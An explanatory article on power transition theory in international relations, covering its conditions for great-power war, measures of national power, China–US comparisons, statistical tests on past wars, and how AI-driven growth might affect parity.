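# Power transition theory and AI-driven growth

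## What power transition theory claims

Power transition theory is a theory in international relations about when the strongest states go to war with one another. Its central claim is that a great-power war is most likely when a fast-growing state whose leaders resent the existing international order catches up with the state that leads that order. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out the theory in *World Politics* in 1958. *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler, 1981; first published in 1980), which he wrote with Jacek Kugler, gave a fuller version and tested it against the record of past wars. Other researchers have since tested and amended the theory, and the rise of China has brought it much new attention.

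The theory was originally about major wars, in which the leading powers fight over who will set the rules of the international system. Most wars are smaller and have other causes. Later researchers have applied the same reasoning to regional rivalries and even civil wars.

### The pyramid

Organski's theory starts from a hierarchy of states, which he pictured as a pyramid. At the top is the dominant state, the most powerful one, which leads the existing order and benefits from it. When he wrote, that was the United States; before that it had been England, and he allowed that it might later be Russia or China. Below the dominant state come the great powers, then the middle and small powers. A great power differs from the dominant state partly in strength and partly in how much it benefits from the order. *Power Transition Theory*, a more recent summary by Tammen, Kugler and Lemke, three researchers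 in Organski's tradition, still gives this hierarchy as one of the main differences between the theory and realism. Like many theories of international politics, realism starts from anarchy, meaning that no government stands above states and each has to look after itself.

In *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, Greve and Levy (2017) explain that the dominant state uses its power to build an "order" of political and economic structures and norms that serves its own interests and also keeps the system stable. Modern examples include trade rules, international institutions and alliances. States that do well under these arrangements support them and receive benefits in return, while other states do badly, or think they do. A state's status quo satisfaction is how far it accepts the existing rules and distribution of benefits.

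Organski explained a strong state's dissatisfaction mostly by timing. Some states reach full strength only after the order has settled and its founders have divided up the advantages. These latecomers, which he called "parvenus", had no hand in writing the rules, and the dominant state and its friends usually offer them only a small part of the benefits. Their leaders have watched their country grow, expect it to keep growing, and come to think that its new power entitles it to a better position in the order. Imperial Germany before 1914 is the usual example, and Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, note that commentators now routinely compare China with it.

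A world with one clearly superior state, a condition known as preponderance, should therefore be fairly peaceful. Satisfied states have no reason to attack the order, and weak, dissatisfied states lack the means. The danger comes from what the theory's users call the challenger, a great power that is dissatisfied with the order and growing faster than the dominant state.

### The three conditions for major war

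Power transition theory claims that a major war is most likely when three conditions hold together. The dominant state and the challenger are at parity, meaning they are roughly equal in power. The challenger is growing faster, so that overtaking, when its power passes the dominant state's, is under way or close. The challenger is also dissatisfied.

In the theory, a challenger's leaders tolerate the international order while their country is much weaker, even if they dislike it, because they would expect to lose a war. As the gap closes, both sides can reasonably hope to win. The dominant state's leaders are unwilling to give up advantages their country has long enjoyed, and the challenger's leaders no longer see why they should wait for concessions. The challenger fights to rewrite the rules and bring its benefits into line with its power. Parity is not enough without the growth condition,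 so Organski and Kugler did not expect a major war between two powers that stayed level for decades, with neither passing the other.

Organski and Kugler call parity with overtaking necessary for major war but not sufficient. If they are right, powers that are far apart in power, or whose ranking is not changing, should not fight a war for leadership of the system, but a challenger may still overtake the dominant power without war. They do not call the condition sufficient because structure explains only part of why wars start. The leaders of a threatened state may not notice the threat or may choose not to fight, and Organski and Kugler expected the beliefs of elites, their negotiating skill and the institutions around them to matter a great deal.

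This makes the claim easier to defend than it may look, because a peaceful overtaking would not count against it, though a great war without parity would. Greve and Levy also observe that the theory's proponents have never specified what, in addition to the necessary conditions, would make war certain, and that some later versions drop the language of necessity and speak only of probabilities. The three conditions also do not show precisely when a quarrel will begin. Relations between the United States and China were fairly stable in the 1990s and 2000s and worsened from the 2010s, but the basic theory gives no reason to expect the change in that decade in particular.

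Organski and Kugler expected the dissatisfied challenger to start the war while it was still the weaker side. But Greve and Levy point out that a challenger that attacks before overtaking will probably lose, so its leaders have good reason to wait. The dominant state's leaders can work this out too, and their best moment to fight is while they are still ahead. This is the motive for preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be relatively weaker later. The danger of war is greatest at or after parity if the challenger waits to attack, but before parity if the dominant state attacks preventively. Greve and Levy treat the choice between these two versions as an empirical question.

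Greve and Levy's own case, the war between Japan and China in 1894–95, fits the version in which the challenger waits. Japan was modernising its economy and army while China resisted change. Japan's leaders resented their country's place in an East Asian hierarchy headed by China, and wanted European governments to recognise Japan as a great power. Several crises passed without war, and Japan decided to fight only after it had reached parity. This is a single regional war, chosen because it illustrates the theory well, so it shows how the mechanism can work but is weak evidence of how often it does.

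In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler also denied that nuclear weapons had changed the structure of power on which international politics rests, and they found that states in nuclear confrontations had not behaved as deterrence theory predicts. A sceptic might object that if two states can destroy each other regardless of which has the larger economy, it is not obvious why the point when their economies become equal should be especially dangerous.

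### The trouble with dissatisfaction

Satisfaction separates a dangerous rise from a harmless one, but researchers have had more trouble measuring it than the theory's other conditions. Organski and Kugler used alliances as their measure, reasoning that alliances tighten when threats grow and that a tight alliance is a sign that elites are willing to fight. Greve and Levy object that a fully satisfied state will also tighten its alliances if someone threatens it. They raise a similar objection to the unqualified claim in *The War Ledger* that satisfied powers do not fight, since Britain in 1914 and 1939 and the United States in 1917 and 1941 were satisfied powers that went to war because they had to.

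Other indicators of a state's satisfaction also have problems. Woosang Kim compared the allies of the dominant state with those of the challenger, assuming that similar alliances reflect similar interests. This is better because it looks at the two states that matter, but governments whose interests agree strongly enough may not bother with a treaty. Some researchers have used the interest rates a state faces, treating high rates as a sign that the state cannot finance its development and is therefore unhappy with the system. But rates also rise when lenders expect a war, so they may partly reflect the approach of war rather than a cause of it. Arms build-ups, like alliances, are an unreliable sign of satisfaction, because a satisfied state will also arm if its rival does.

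None of these captures what Organski meant, which was the gap between the benefits leaders think they deserve and the benefits they get. Greve and Levy think this difficulty helps explain why most empirical studies of power transitions have concentrated on power and left satisfaction aside. Much of the statistical evidence for the theory is therefore about parity and growth, with the third condition missing or badly measured. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), which discusses a critical book by the political scientist Steve Chan, reports that even J. Patrick Rhamey, a defender of the theory, concedes that researchers have not fully solved the problem.

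This worry matters in practice when the theory is applied to China. Chan accepts that China is rising but finds the evidence that it wants to overturn the status quo inconclusive at best, and he judged the United States under the first Trump administration more revisionist than China. Someone who agrees with him could fully accept power transition theory and still not expect a war.

### Why equality does not keep the peace

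Organski was arguing against the much older balance-of-power theory, which holds that peace is most likely when power is roughly equal among the great powers or between their alliances, and that war becomes likely when one side pulls ahead, because the stronger side will use its advantage to attack. The theory assumes that every state wants as much power as it can get. Weak states therefore band together against strong ones, coalitions form and dissolve, and the system keeps returning to a rough equilibrium. If it fails to do so by itself, an uncommitted power joins the weaker side, a role historians have often given Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

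Organski and Kugler found several parts of this account odd. It assumes that every state except the balancer wants to exploit its strength, but by the theory's own rules the balancer ought to help one coalition crush the other and then turn on its partner. States' appetite for power also seems to change over time. Sweden was once a feared aggressor and is now a model of peacefulness, while the United States moved from isolation to worldwide involvement.

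Their deeper disagreement was about where power comes from. Balance-of-power theory treats a state's own resources as more or less fixed, so states gain strength mainly by winning allies or detaching them from an opponent. Organski and Kugler thought the largest force in modern history was internal development, which makes states powerful at different times and speeds. In their view, differences in power between countries of similar size come mainly from economic productivity and from how well the political system gathers people and resources for national purposes. Later theorists often reduce this to a formula in which power equals gross domestic product multiplied by political capacity. Organski divided national growth into stages, and a large country can gain a great deal of power during the middle one.

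*The War Ledger* supports this view with a study of how countries recovered from major wars. Organski and Kugler found that the losers made up their losses in less than twenty years, and that all the combatants ended up about where they would have been without the war. If that holds up, even total defeat changes the ranking of states less than a few decades of uneven growth does.

The two theories therefore make opposite predictions about what would happen if China's power came to equal that of the United States. On the balance-of-power view, neither country would attack, because neither could count on winning. On Organski's view, this would be the most dangerous configuration the system can produce, and the world would be safer if either country were far ahead. Because the predictions differ so sharply, researchers can test the theories against the historical record.

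Organski and Kugler also considered a third model, collective security, which inspired the peace settlement after the First World War. Its supporters agreed with Organski that an unequal distribution of power keeps the peace. They hoped to create that inequality by having all states pledge to oppose any aggressor. This requires governments to agree on who the aggressor is and care enough to act, and Organski and Kugler doubted that they reliably do either. In power transition theory, the inequality comes from growth, which no one can promise in advance.

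### Where parity begins and ends

To use the theory, one needs a number for "roughly equal". Greve and Levy give the conventional starting line: a challenger reaches parity when it has 80% of the dominant state's power. Researchers usually close the band at 120%. If *C* is the challenger's power and *D* the dominant state's, then parity means

0.8 ≤ *C*/*D* ≤ 1.2,

overtaking happens when *C*/*D* passes 1, and the parity period is the run of years in which the ratio stays inside the band. Set the dominant state's power at 100, and the challenger enters parity at 80, overtakes at 100 and leaves at 120, by which time it is the preponderant power itself.

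These thresholds are a convention. Organski's reasoning gives no basis for choosing 80% over 75% or 85%. The band is also slightly asymmetrical, since when the challenger stands at 120% of the old leader, the old leader stands at about 83% of the challenger. A symmetrical band would run up to 125%. Greve and Levy describe the definition as relatively uncontested among power transition theorists, but it has critics outside the tradition. Ja Ian Chong, in the discussion led by DiCicco and colleagues, reports Chan's complaint that the line between parity and dominance is arbitrary.

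The complaint is fair, but it does limited damage to the theory. The risk of war presumably changes by degrees as two states converge, and nobody supposes that a challenger at 79% is harmless. The cut-off determines which years and pairs of states researchers count as dangerous, so it can change the results of a test. The choice of what to measure as power can change them more.

Many readers will know a similar idea, "Thucydides's Trap", the Harvard scholar Graham Allison's term for the pressure towards conflict when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Allison illustrates it with sixteen historical cases. Power transition theory is decades older. It is also more specific, because it ties the danger of conflict to measured parity and a dissatisfied challenger. DiCicco and colleagues treat the two as distinct but suggest that Allison owes the older theory a considerable debt.

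Organski's account depends on one country growing faster than another. He had in mind industrialisation, which takes decades and which other governments can watch as it happens. Artificial intelligence might make growth much faster than that, and some countries might gain more than others. If a challenger gained more, it would reach parity sooner and might pass through it in a few years, which could leave less time for a war to start or alarm the dominant state more. If the dominant state gained more, it might pull so far ahead that parity never came. Would war still be most likely at parity if AI made growth much faster?

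## How uneven growth brings two powers level, and how power is measured

Organski thought that states draw level in power mainly because they industrialise at different times. He reasoned that if every country had industrialised at once and at the same speed, international relations would have changed a great deal, but the distribution of power might not have. Instead, industry began in England and spread slowly, so each country grew rapidly while others had not yet started or had already finished. His encyclopedia entry *Power Transition*, from the 1960s, divides each country's path into three stages.

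### Three stages of national growth

Organski called the first stage potential power. Most people are subsistence farmers, capital is scarce, and the government has little contact with ordinary people except to tax them. Such a country may have an enormous population and still have little influence abroad, because nobody has organised its people and resources. His example was India, which other governments already treated with some deference because of what it might become.

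The second stage is transitional growth, when the country moves from farming to industry. Output per person rises, and death rates fall sharply, so the population grows. The central government becomes larger, more efficient and more involved in people's lives, and nationalist feeling is often strong. Since all these changes add to power and happen together, the country pulls ahead of other poor countries and narrows the gap with rich ones. Organski placed the Soviet Union near the end of this stage.

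In the third stage, power maturity, a country is highly industrial and keeps growing, but more slowly. The United States and western Europe had reached it when Organski wrote. A mature country keeps the sources of its power, but its relative power falls while others are still in the middle stage. Much of the middle stage's growth comes from changes a country can make only once, such as moving most of its farmers into factories.

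A latecomer's population determines whether its growth matters to the dominant state. A small country could reach American living standards without ever approaching American power. *The problem is not a power transition* (Mazarr, 2022) gives figures for 2021 that illustrate the importance of population. American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, was about $23 trillion, or $69,000 per person, which implies about 333 million people. China had about 1.4 billion people, or 4.2 times as many, so its economy would equal America's once its output per person reached about 24% of the American level. In 2021 it was already about 17%.

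Tammen and colleagues credit the theory with forecasting China's rise as early as 1958. That is a notable success because China was then very poor. The forecast required only China's size and the assumption that it would industrialise.

Organski was less sure that mature economies must slow down. He described the slowdown as the experience of Western countries so far, presumed that the Soviet Union and eventually China would slow down too, and added that only the future could prove this presumption right. He also wrote that automation might be an exception, giving mature countries a further burst of power and extending their lead, although he thought it would eventually destroy the nation-state.

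Artificial intelligence could test that exception if it proves to be a general-purpose technology, one that changes work in most industries, as steam and electricity did. A mature country would then have a new source of rapid growth that did not depend on moving workers out of farming. This would not necessarily favour the United States, because China is also approaching maturity and a second burst of growth there would undo the slowdown that Organski expected. He also thought the theory would stop applying around 2050, when every country had industrialised, but it could still apply after that date if there were a new round of uneven growth.

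The second burst has not yet appeared in American growth figures. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the American economy would grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, supported partly by AI investment, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026). Imports offset part of that boost because much of the equipment comes from abroad, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026).

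### What the theory counts, and what AI could change

In power transition theory, power is GDP multiplied by political capacity. Because GDP is population multiplied by output per person, a 10% gain in population, output per person or political capacity raises power by 10%.

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted through the American Political Science Association before peer review, applies this framework to AI. It argues that researchers usually treat AI as a separate capability or as a matter for one sector, and so miss its effect on the sources of power. Since the theory already derives power from demographic, economic and political capacity, a technology that acts on all three fits into it easily. The paper is conceptual, and its main contribution is to show where AI belongs in the theory, not how large its effects would be.

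AI affects growth most directly through productivity, and economists' forecasts of that effect differ enormously. For China, AI's ability to make up for a shrinking population could matter just as much. If software and robots can do the work of missing workers, population decline reduces a state's output less than it would have before. Mazarr cites projections that China's population will fall to between 500 and 800 million by 2100, so China has more to gain from this than a country with a stable population. But replacing workers with machines would also reduce the value of China's greatest advantage, a population four times that of the United States.

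AI's effect on political capacity is harder to predict. AI might help a government collect taxes and run its services, but private companies own most of the leading systems in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts American private investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The gap is very large, even though the figures cover different years and the second excludes military spending. In the theory's terms, the wealth these companies create adds to American power only as far as the government can tax it, buy what they make or direct their work.

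OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security*, which Laird (2026) comments on in a piece of the same name, makes a similar argument. The company's researchers interviewed former defence secretaries and national security advisers, and concluded that AI would affect international security most by changing the foundations of national power, and less through autonomous weapons or cyber operations. OpenAI has an interest in believing that its product is this important, but the conclusion is close to what Organski's theory would predict.

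### How researchers measure power

In 1958 Organski proposed using a country's total output to measure its power, since a government that feels threatened can redirect money from civilian to military uses. Researchers now use GDP, but to compare two countries they have to convert one currency into another, and there are two ways to do that.

Countries' economies can be compared at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for the fact that many goods and services are cheaper in poorer countries. A Chinese soldier's wage or a ship built in a Chinese yard costs less in dollars than its American equivalent, so market rates understate what China can do with its own resources. PPP overstates what China can buy abroad, where it pays the same price as everyone else for oil or foreign technology. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) weights countries' growth rates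 by PPP to calculate a world average, but adds up government budgets and trade balances at market rates.

The most widely used alternative to GDP is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It is the equally weighted average of a state's share of the world total on six indicators: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. Three of these count people and none measures output per person, so the index is bound to favour a populous country like China. *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) criticises it severely for other reasons. The shares change when states join or leave the international system, which makes comparisons over long periods unreliable. The index also greatly exaggerated the Soviet Union's strength, because the Soviet government put so much into its military.

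Another measure, surplus domestic product, subtracts what people need in order to survive. Its creators set this at $3 per person per day, so

surplus = GDP − (365 × $3 × population).

For 1.4 billion people, that comes to about $1.5 trillion a year. This would have been a large share of China's economy a few decades ago but is a small share now, which is why Fisunoglu and colleagues find that the measure gives nearly the same ranking and overtaking date as GDP.

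Fisunoglu's group, which includes Jacek Kugler, prefers to measure power as GDP multiplied by "absolute political extraction", a score for how effectively a government mobilises its society. To calculate it, they first estimate the most tax a country could raise, given factors such as its exports, education, mining and agriculture. The closer actual revenue is to that maximum, the higher the country's tax score. They then multiply the tax score by a life expectancy score, a proxy for what the government gives back. Both scores run from 0 to 1. An older version of the measure compared governments only with others at a similar level of development, so it could compare Britain with Germany but was much less accurate for comparing the United States with China.

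Fisunoglu and colleagues judge their weighted measure the most accurate, but their evidence is mostly that its results look right to them. Some changes in the measure are also questionable. They attribute part of China's rapid catch-up after 2010 to a fall in the American extraction score. A tax cut lowers that score, but a government that cuts taxes in peacetime may still be able to raise them in a war.

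The choice of measure matters because power transition theory is about changes in relative power, and measures that agree on how powerful states are can disagree on how that power changes. In their data, GDP and weighted GDP have a correlation of 0.98 for levels of power but 0.59 for year-to-year changes. For year-to-year changes in CINC and weighted GDP, the correlation is only 0.11.

The political scientist Michael Beckley has proposed a measure that goes much further in subtracting costs. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains that he subtracts each country's liabilities from its assets and treats the difference as its power. A large population is an asset, but the state also has to feed and police it. Because such costs are hard to add up directly, Beckley approximates net power by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. History partly supports this approach. China was a vast empire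 when it lost the opium wars to Britain, a much smaller country with a much more productive economy.

The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. GDP multiplied by GDP per person is the same as GDP squared divided by population. If *r* is China's GDP as a share of America's, and *p* is its population as a multiple of America's, then

China's net power ÷ America's net power = *r*² ÷ *p*.

With *p* at 4.2, China would have only 24% of American net power when the two economies became equal. Its economy would have to be about 1.8 times as large as America's to enter the parity band, and just over twice as large to overtake America in net power. Anyone who uses this measure is in effect assuming that a country of China's size must do far more than catch up economically before it becomes a challenger. Fisunoglu and colleagues object to the milder adjustment in surplus domestic product because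 poor societies can mobilise very well, as North Vietnam did against the richer South. Their objection applies more strongly to Beckley's formula.

### China and the United States on each measure

At market exchange rates, China's economy has never caught up with America's. On Mazarr's figures it was about 77% the size of America's in 2021, just short of the conventional 80% threshold. By 2025 the ratio had fallen to about 63%. StatisticsTimes' *China GDP* (2026), which uses the IMF's October 2025 data, puts China's GDP that year at $19.4 trillion, some $11.2 trillion less than that of the United States. China's share of the world economy also peaked in 2021, at 18.5%, and was 16.6% in 2025. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* reports that the IMF projected a 2026 GDP of $31.8 trillion for the United States and about $20.7 trillion for China, a ratio of about 65%.

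At PPP, StatisticsTimes' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026) instead puts China ahead, by 11.7 trillion international dollars in 2026. An international dollar buys what a US dollar buys in America, so American GDP is $31.8 trillion on both measures. China's is about $43.5 trillion, or 137% of America's. The table lists these ratios beside the dates that Fisunoglu and colleagues found for China overtaking America.

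| Measure | When China drew level | China compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| CINC | Overtook in 1995 | Clearly ahead |
| GDP at PPP | Overtook around 2015 | About 137% in 2026 |
| GDP weighted by political extraction | Approached parity around 2019 | Near parity in 2019 |
| GDP at market rates | Has not overtaken; about 77% in 2021 | About 65% in 2026 |
| Beckley's net measure, at market rates | Has not come close; about 13% in 2021 | About 10% in 2026 |

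Where the two countries stand in power transition theory therefore depends on the measure. At PPP, the parity period is already over, and it passed without a war. By weighted GDP, it was beginning or under way around 2019. At market rates it has never begun, and on the net measure it is a remote prospect. A theorist who chose the measure after the fact could fit the theory to almost any outcome.

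None of the measures is clearly the right one. Fisunoglu and colleagues dismiss CINC partly because few people would accept that China is already far more powerful than the United States. But they recommend GDP, preferably at PPP, for long-term comparisons, and China's GDP at PPP is now 137% of America's, well beyond the parity band. The same objection should therefore apply to PPP. The net measure also depends heavily on the exchange rate, putting China at about 45% of American net power in 2026 with PPP figures and 10% at market rates.

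GDP at market exchange rates is probably closer to the ordinary view that the United States is still ahead, but it can mislead about change, because a country can produce more each year and still fall behind in dollars. China's official growth rate stayed above America's from 2021 to 2025, while its market-rate GDP fell from 77% to 63% of the American figure. The fall must therefore have come from prices and exchange rates. The IMF's October 2026 forecasts, as reported by SteelOrbis, illustrate the effect of prices. The IMF expects China to grow by 4.5% in 2026 and the United States by 2.3%, after allowing for inflation, but it expects consumer prices to rise by 1% in China and 3.6% in the United States. Adding prices to growth gives roughly 5.5% for China and 5.9% for the United States, so at a constant exchange rate the ratio would hardly move. This is only an approximation, since consumer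 prices are a rough guide to prices across the whole economy.

The exchange rate depends partly on Chinese policy. Setser (2026), in *The World Should Not Ignore China’s Undervalued Currency*, uses the IMF's own method to estimate that the yuan is about 20% too low, or 30% to 35% too low after correcting what he regards as errors in China's trade and investment figures. He says that state banks have been buying around $50 billion of foreign currency a month to hold it down. If the yuan rose by 20% against the dollar and nothing else changed, China's ratio for 2026 would be about 78%. If it rose by 30% to 35%, the ratio would be between 85% and 88%, inside the parity band. These calculations are simplified, since a stronger yuan would hurt China's exports and Setser's figures concern the currency's overall value, not just its rate against the dollar. Still, a government's currency policy can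 move its country across the threshold that researchers use to decide whether a war is likely. The yuan was rising by November 2026, which Wang (2026), in *Trade Surplus, Capital Inflows Drive Yuan’s Rise*, attributes to strong exports and foreign investment in Chinese assets.

### Is China still rising?

*BIP-Vergleich zeigt* (2026), a German financial news report, says that new forecasts no longer show China catching the United States, though until recently many people assumed it would become the world's largest economy. Beckley goes further and argues that no great power is now rising. In an April 2026 interview with Tufts Now, he defined a rising power as one that is growing economically and advancing militarily much faster than the global average. He said such powers appeared with the Industrial Revolution and depended on growing populations. In his view, those conditions no longer hold,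 because rich countries are ageing, new entrants face established competitors, and the leading powers organise global production in ways that make it hard for others to build complete industries.

Beckley thinks China's position is worse than most. He points to its slowing growth, shrinking population, debts of more than 300% of GDP, and dependence on imported oil and export markets. Mazarr had made a similar argument in 2022. He expected China to approach American power without matching it, and noted that no earlier rising power had been so far behind the leading one in wealth per person.

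The IMF's forecasts partly support this argument. The IMF expects China's growth to fall from 5% in 2025 to 4.5% in 2026 and 4% in 2027, while the world economy grows by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. By 2027 China would be growing only 0.6 percentage points faster than the world, which is hard to call "much faster". But power transition theory compares the challenger with the dominant state, and China would still be growing 1.7 points faster than the United States that year. By the theory's definition, China would still be gaining, though more slowly.

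Other evidence suggests that the gap is still closing. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scores countries' military strength and influence in Asia. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Военное преимущество США перед Китаем существенно сократилось*, the institute's latest index gave the United States 78.9 points out of 100 and China 73.6, the smallest gap since 2018. The gap narrowed partly because the war with Iran that began in February 2026 had weakened the United States, using up long-range missiles and drawing equipment and attention away from Asia. The index also covers only China's own region, so it is weak evidence about a contest for world leadership. The American lead in military capability was still about 15 points.

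Beckley told Tufts Now that the United States has great difficulty turning its potential advantages into usable forces, and he blamed political polarisation and regional inequality, among other things. Political extraction is meant to capture this weakness, but Beckley's net measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per person, leaves it out and may therefore overstate the American lead. He also does not think a weaker China would be safer, since he believes rising powers often become more aggressive when their growth slows.

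Mazarr also objected to comparing China with the United States alone, because China faces a group of states that support the existing order. In 2021, the United States, Japan, Australia and Taiwan together produced about $30.7 trillion, against China's $17.7 trillion. China's output was therefore about 58% of its rivals' in the year when it came closest to the United States alone. But this comparison assumes that the allies would fight, and governments do not always do so when expected. Mazarr concluded that China's dissatisfaction was more dangerous than any overtaking of the United States.

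China's forecast lead over the United States in growth for 2027, 1.7 percentage points, is also small enough for AI to reverse. If AI added two points a year to American growth and nothing to China's, China would stop gaining even in real terms. If AI added two points to China's growth alone, the gap would more than double.

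## Statistical tests of parity, overtaking and war

Tests of power transition theory on past wars can give different answers depending on how power is measured, as can comparisons of China and the United States today. Researchers also have very few great-power wars to study. The best-known evidence for the theory is a table of twenty cases in *The War Ledger*, and many later studies test whether the pattern in it is real.

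### Twenty cases and five wars

Organski and Kugler studied the strongest powers between 1860 and 1980, which they called contenders because they could fight over leadership of the system. They compared the contenders two at a time over periods of about twenty years, since they thought the balance between two countries needed roughly that long to shift substantially. In four cases one state was preponderant, and none of these pairs went to war. In six cases the two states were at parity and neither overtook the other, and again none went to war. In the remaining ten cases the states were at parity and one overtook the other, and five of these pairs went to war.

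All five wars therefore fell in the group where the theory says they should. To see how likely this would be by luck, suppose that overtaking has nothing to do with war and that the five wars land at random among the twenty cases. There are 15,504 ways to pick five cases out of twenty, and in 252 of them all five are among the ten cases of overtaking. The probability is

252 ÷ 15,504 ≈ 1.6%.

That is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But the same calculation gives weaker results for each part of the theory taken separately. If the five wars were distributed by chance, there would be a 28% probability that none fell in the four cases of preponderance, so the table is very weak evidence that preponderance is safer than parity. Among the sixteen pairs at parity, the probability that all five wars would fall in the ten with overtaking is 5.8%. Most of the support in the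 table is for the claim about overtaking.

Even 1.6% makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because several of the five warring pairs come from the same world wars. Two states that fight Germany in the same war are not two independent tests of the theory. If the five pairs represent three separate wars, merging the pairs from each war into one case leaves eighteen cases, eight of them with overtaking, and the chance that all three wars fall among those eight is about 7%. If the pairs represent only two wars, the chance is about 15%. These figures are still rough, since the same two countries can appear in several periods, so the peaceful cases are not independent either.

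### A replication with other data

Houweling and Siccama raised "very serious objections" to Organski and Kugler's procedure in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (1988) and repeated the analysis with different data. They gave detailed counts in *Escalation to world war* (1992). One of their concerns was that a researcher who looks at the twenty years before each war has used the outcome to decide where to look. They instead divided 1816 to 1975 into eight fixed periods, most of them about twenty years long, although two still end in 1914 and 1939.

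Within each period they paired every major power with every other, which gave 119 cases. They measured power with Charles Doran and W. Parsons's index of capability shares. A pair was unequal if the two shares differed by 20% or more. They counted every war, however small, with at least one major power on each side. They also ran the test separately for the three or four strongest states in each period. The table shows their results beside those of 1980.

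| Wars as a share of cases | Unequal | Equal, no overtaking | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski and Kugler, contenders | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Houweling and Siccama, three or four strongest | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Houweling and Siccama, all major powers | 17 of 75 (23%) | 4 of 18 (22%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |

War was about twice as common with overtaking as without it among all the major powers, and about three times as common among the strongest. If the eleven wars among the strongest had been distributed at random, eight or more would have been in the overtaking group about 5% of the time. Pairs at parity without overtaking were no more likely to fight than unequal pairs. This agrees with Organski and Kugler's view that two powers can stay equal in power for decades without a major war, and counts against popular versions of the theory in which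 equality itself is dangerous.

However, this test did find wars without overtaking. They made up three of the eleven wars among the strongest states and 21 of the 33 among all major powers. A defender could reply that the theory concerns only major wars between a dominant state and its challenger, while this test includes smaller wars and lesser rivals. That is a fair reply to the figures for all major powers, but the three wars among the strongest states are harder to dismiss. These data support overtaking as a risk factor much better than as a necessary condition.

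Houweling and Siccama repeated the test with narrower definitions of equality, at 10% and 5%. The number of equal pairs without overtaking fell from 18 to 10 and then to 2, but the link between overtaking and war remained significant at each threshold. This partly answers the complaint that the usual parity band is arbitrary, because the result depends on which states passed each other and changes little with the width of the band.

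Some of the overtakings are doubtful. When a state joined the list of major powers with a higher score than an existing member, Houweling and Siccama counted it as having overtaken that member. The United States joined in 1900 and China in 1950. They report that China, the United States and Britain experienced both a transition and a war between 1946 and 1965, and the war must be the Korean War. But China's entry in 1950 was a change in classification, and rapid Chinese economic growth is not a plausible cause of that war.

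The warring pairs are also no more independent than they were in 1980, because all 33 came from the major-power wars of 1816 to 1975, which by the usual lists number fewer than a dozen. Counting several pairs from one war can weaken the apparent support for the theory as well as strengthen it, since a state that enters a war to support an ally may end up fighting a much stronger country that it was never close to overtaking. Houweling and Siccama were cautious about their significance tests for a different reason. They had studied every case in the period, so they had no wider population to generalise to, and they reported the figures mainly so that other researchers could compare results.

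Houweling and Siccama also asked whether involvement in an overtaking made a state more likely to fight any of the leading powers. Of 20 states that passed another or fell behind one during a period, 14 went to war. Two of the other eight also went to war, Britain in the Crimean War and the United States in the Second World War. Their opponents, Russia and Germany, had been through a transition, so Houweling and Siccama suggested that a transition somewhere in the conflict might be necessary after all. They also offered reasons why the six peaceful states had not fought, including alliances, nuclear deterrence and Russia's exhaustion after a recent war. Each explanation is plausible, but they chose them after seeing the results, and almost any pattern could be explained that way.

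### Counting allies

Organski limited his theory to the industrial age, but Woosang Kim thought it could cover earlier centuries if researchers counted allies as part of a state's strength. Kim tested this on the period from 1648 to 1815 in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (1992). He built a new index from army size, population and naval power, then adjusted it for the support each state could expect from others. He inferred that support from how similar the states' alliances were, so two states could count as allies without signing a treaty with each other.

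Kim found that war became much more likely as the two sides approached equality. In his data the weaker side's adjusted power ranged from 15% of the stronger side's to 100%. If *x* is that ratio, his estimate of the effect on the probability of war, with other variables held constant, is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−3.139*x*)).

This gives about 62% at *x* = 0.15 and 96% at *x* = 1. These levels cannot be right, because the formula gives an even chance of war against an opponent with no power. Comparing the odds of war (the probability of war divided by the probability of peace) at different power ratios is more informative. The odds are about 14 times as high at equality as at the lowest ratio, and they rise by a factor of 1.9 as the ratio goes from 80% to 100%. The formula assumes a smooth increase, so it cannot show whether the risk changes abruptly at the edge of the parity band.

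Kim acknowledged that the data for these centuries are crude. His index has no direct measure of wealth, though he thought naval power probably tracked it. He left out Austria, Prussia, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire because he lacked naval data for them. This is a serious gap, since Austria and Prussia were among the main enemies in the wars of the mid-eighteenth century. Kim split large wars into pairs of states, including ten pairs from 1800 to 1815, and warned readers to treat his significance tests only as a guide to the relative strength of the associations.

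If allies count, as they do in Kim's approach, comparing China with the United States alone is less useful than comparing two groups of states. Mazarr's comparison of China with a US-led group is closer to what Kim measured, although one would also have to add China's own partners. China could then approach parity if American allies joined its side or drifted away from the United States, even if its own economy grew no faster.

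### What survives a change of measure

These studies measure power in very different ways. Organski and Kugler used national output, Houweling and Siccama used capability shares, and Kim used armies, navies and population. The finding that war is more common when one great power overtakes another holds with both output and capability shares. This is encouraging because different measures of power agree poorly on year-to-year changes.

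Using a new measure does not add wars to the data, however, and both Organski and Kugler's test and Houweling and Siccama's replication depend heavily on the two world wars. They are therefore better seen as analyses of the same events than as independent confirmations. Kim's study includes other wars but supports a slightly different claim. He found that equality itself raised the risk of war, while Houweling and Siccama found no extra risk at parity unless one state overtook the other. The difference could come from the period studied, the treatment of allies or the measure, and these results are not enough to tell which.

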